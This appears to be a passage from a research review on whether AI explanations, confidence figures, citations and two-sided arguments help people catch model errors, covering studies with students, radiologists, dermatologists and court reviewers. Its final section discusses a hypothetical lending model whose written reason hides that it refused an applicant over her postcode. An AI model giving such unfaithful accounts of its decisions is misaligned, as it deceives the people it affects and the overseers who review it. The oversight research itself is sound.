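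In one version, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the formula used earlier for clean replays gives an upper limit of 18% for the share of people who might still accept at least one wrong exit. This version is also a poor model for real reviews, because a program that could detect the crossing could reject the exit without asking anyone.

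The same trade-off applies to the bank's reviewer. Suppose 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong and she needs 20 minutes to check one properly. She'll spend an average of 400 minutes, nearly seven hours, for each error she finds. If the explanation points her to the exact line in the file that shows whether the recommendation is right, and the check takes two minutes, that falls to 40 minutes. With 100 files a day, she can't spend 20 minutes on each, but she might manage two.

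### Fluent explanations and probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared written explanations with other kinds of help. They gave students ten visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers, and chose the puzzles so that the AI system was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 students saw the system's answer with a written explanation. When the system was wrong, these students chose the right answer 16.2% of the time. Another group of 20, who saw the system's probability for each of the eight options, did so 37.5% of the time.

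The experiment doesn't establish that fluent writing hides errors that a confidence figure would reveal. Across the four groups that had AI help, the difference in correction rates was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). If the kind of help made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5.5% of the time, and the usual cutoff is 5%. On its own, that would still leave the result as weak evidence.

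The bigger problem is that the groups differed in other ways. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for this kind of puzzle. Each group also had its own set of puzzles, so DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct. The probabilities covered every option, so students could see which answer ranked second and try it. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups with AI help.

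A second experiment in the same paper points the other way. Eighty students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI system that was right on six questions out of ten:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by a language model | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 36.2% | 55.5% |
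| Probability for each option | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Nothing else | 27.5% | 48.5% |

The advantage in accuracy is clear, but the advantage in correcting errors is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for both results, which looks like a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are better for explaining a verbal argument than a visual pattern. The probabilities were also less useful here, because the model was often very confident in its wrong answers. Another possible reason is that the researchers had asked the model for a sentence or two about every option, so students could compare the options, much like someone who can see the route to each exit.

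In the two experiments, people left errors uncorrected whether they saw explanations or probabilities. Even the most successful group corrected no more than half of the wrong answers. The experiments don't show whether explanations are better or worse than probabilities.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for counting their errors. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI system's answer, then its explanation. The explanation raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

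### Experiments with professionals

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

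Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came with only a few words, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether those words were correct. The gain seems to have come instead from radiologists being somewhat more willing to accept correct diagnoses with the full explanation, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%). The explanations still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, but they had no significant effect on the cases where its correctness was the same in every format.

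Citations can make errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. They rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

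In cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who judged that none of the passages supported the model's answer kept their own answer 23 of 25 times. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs only 8 of 23 times. This second group had checked the passages, as the experiment required, but the check misled them. A passage can be about the disease the model named without showing that the patient has it.

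The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which passages looked convincing. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have rated them more favorably because the answer had already persuaded them.

Quotations worked better in a legal task. A court can rule for the creditor by default when someone doesn't respond to a debt collection lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 such rulings in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. It also tested an assistant that checks a case against each legal requirement and quotes the relevant parts of the court filings. Reviewers who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that otherwise meant a long search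 through documents, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

Fok and Weld would predict this, because finding a sentence in a thick file takes much longer than reading it. Quotations also suit this task unusually well. Unlike a doctor, who can't tell from a textbook what is wrong with a patient, a reviewer can tell from the file whether a creditor filed a certain document. But the comparison group had no AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from the recommendations rather than the quotations.

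### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade people too easily, a system could also give the case against its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates on science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half of the AI system's answers were wrong. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 58.0% when given an argument in favour, 54.0% when given the model's full reasoning text, and 46.9% when given arguments for and against.

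The results are in the order one would hope for, but each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers. The difference between 54.2% and 46.9% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a larger effect among people reporting illegal online content under EU rules. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" assistance raised the share who picked the correct legal provision by 28 percentage points compared with a conventional explanation. Evaluative systems generally give evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person.

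Simply listing alternatives doesn't have this effect. A third group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with no argument against the first. When the first was wrong, they still gave it as their own diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, much more often than radiologists who saw only one diagnosis.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people accepted no more wrong verdicts with explanations built from extracts of the evidence than with no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. They could do this because they had the evidence in front of them.

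### A right answer and a true reason

All these experiments measure how well people judge the AI system's answer, but a regulator often needs to know whether the stated reason was the basis for the decision.

The maze experiments show that people can use an explanation to verify an answer even if it doesn't describe how the answer was chosen. No AI system solved the mazes. The researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong and produced routes to match, so the routes were post-hoc rationalizations. But a route that crossed no walls still proved that the exit was right.

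Fok and Weld accept this. They argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone verify the answer, and they treat regulatory audits as a separate use. That standard is reasonable for a doctor, whose patient needs the right diagnosis however the system reached it. It doesn't help the loan applicant, because a reviewer can confirm that the lending policy allows a refusal without learning whether her postcode affected the decision. A reviewer who notices that a clerk mistyped her debt has shown that the decision was wrong, but not that the system's stated reason was false.

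*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates explanations that help people judge an answer from those that help them predict a model's other answers. The second kind is closer to what a regulator needs, though neither kind shows what caused the answer.

There is much less evidence on whether people can recognise a true reason, and it isn't encouraging. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. A different model wrote those arguments after the answer was given, so they could not have influenced it.

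People also check reasons less closely when they agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice errors planted in its reasoning. A reviewer who already thinks the applicant is a bad risk is therefore less likely to question a letter saying she was refused because of her debts, even if the model refused her because of her postcode.

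To measure this, researchers would need decisions whose causes they already knew. They could plant a postcode flag that changes a model's recommendation, give reviewers a mixture of true and false letters explaining it, and count how many they sort correctly. Some reviewers would have only the letters, while others could also change a fact in the file and run the model again. None of the experiments above did this. If the maze results carry over, reviewers will probably rerun the model when they can remove the flag and see new results within a minute, but probably not when they have to send the bank a written request for each change.
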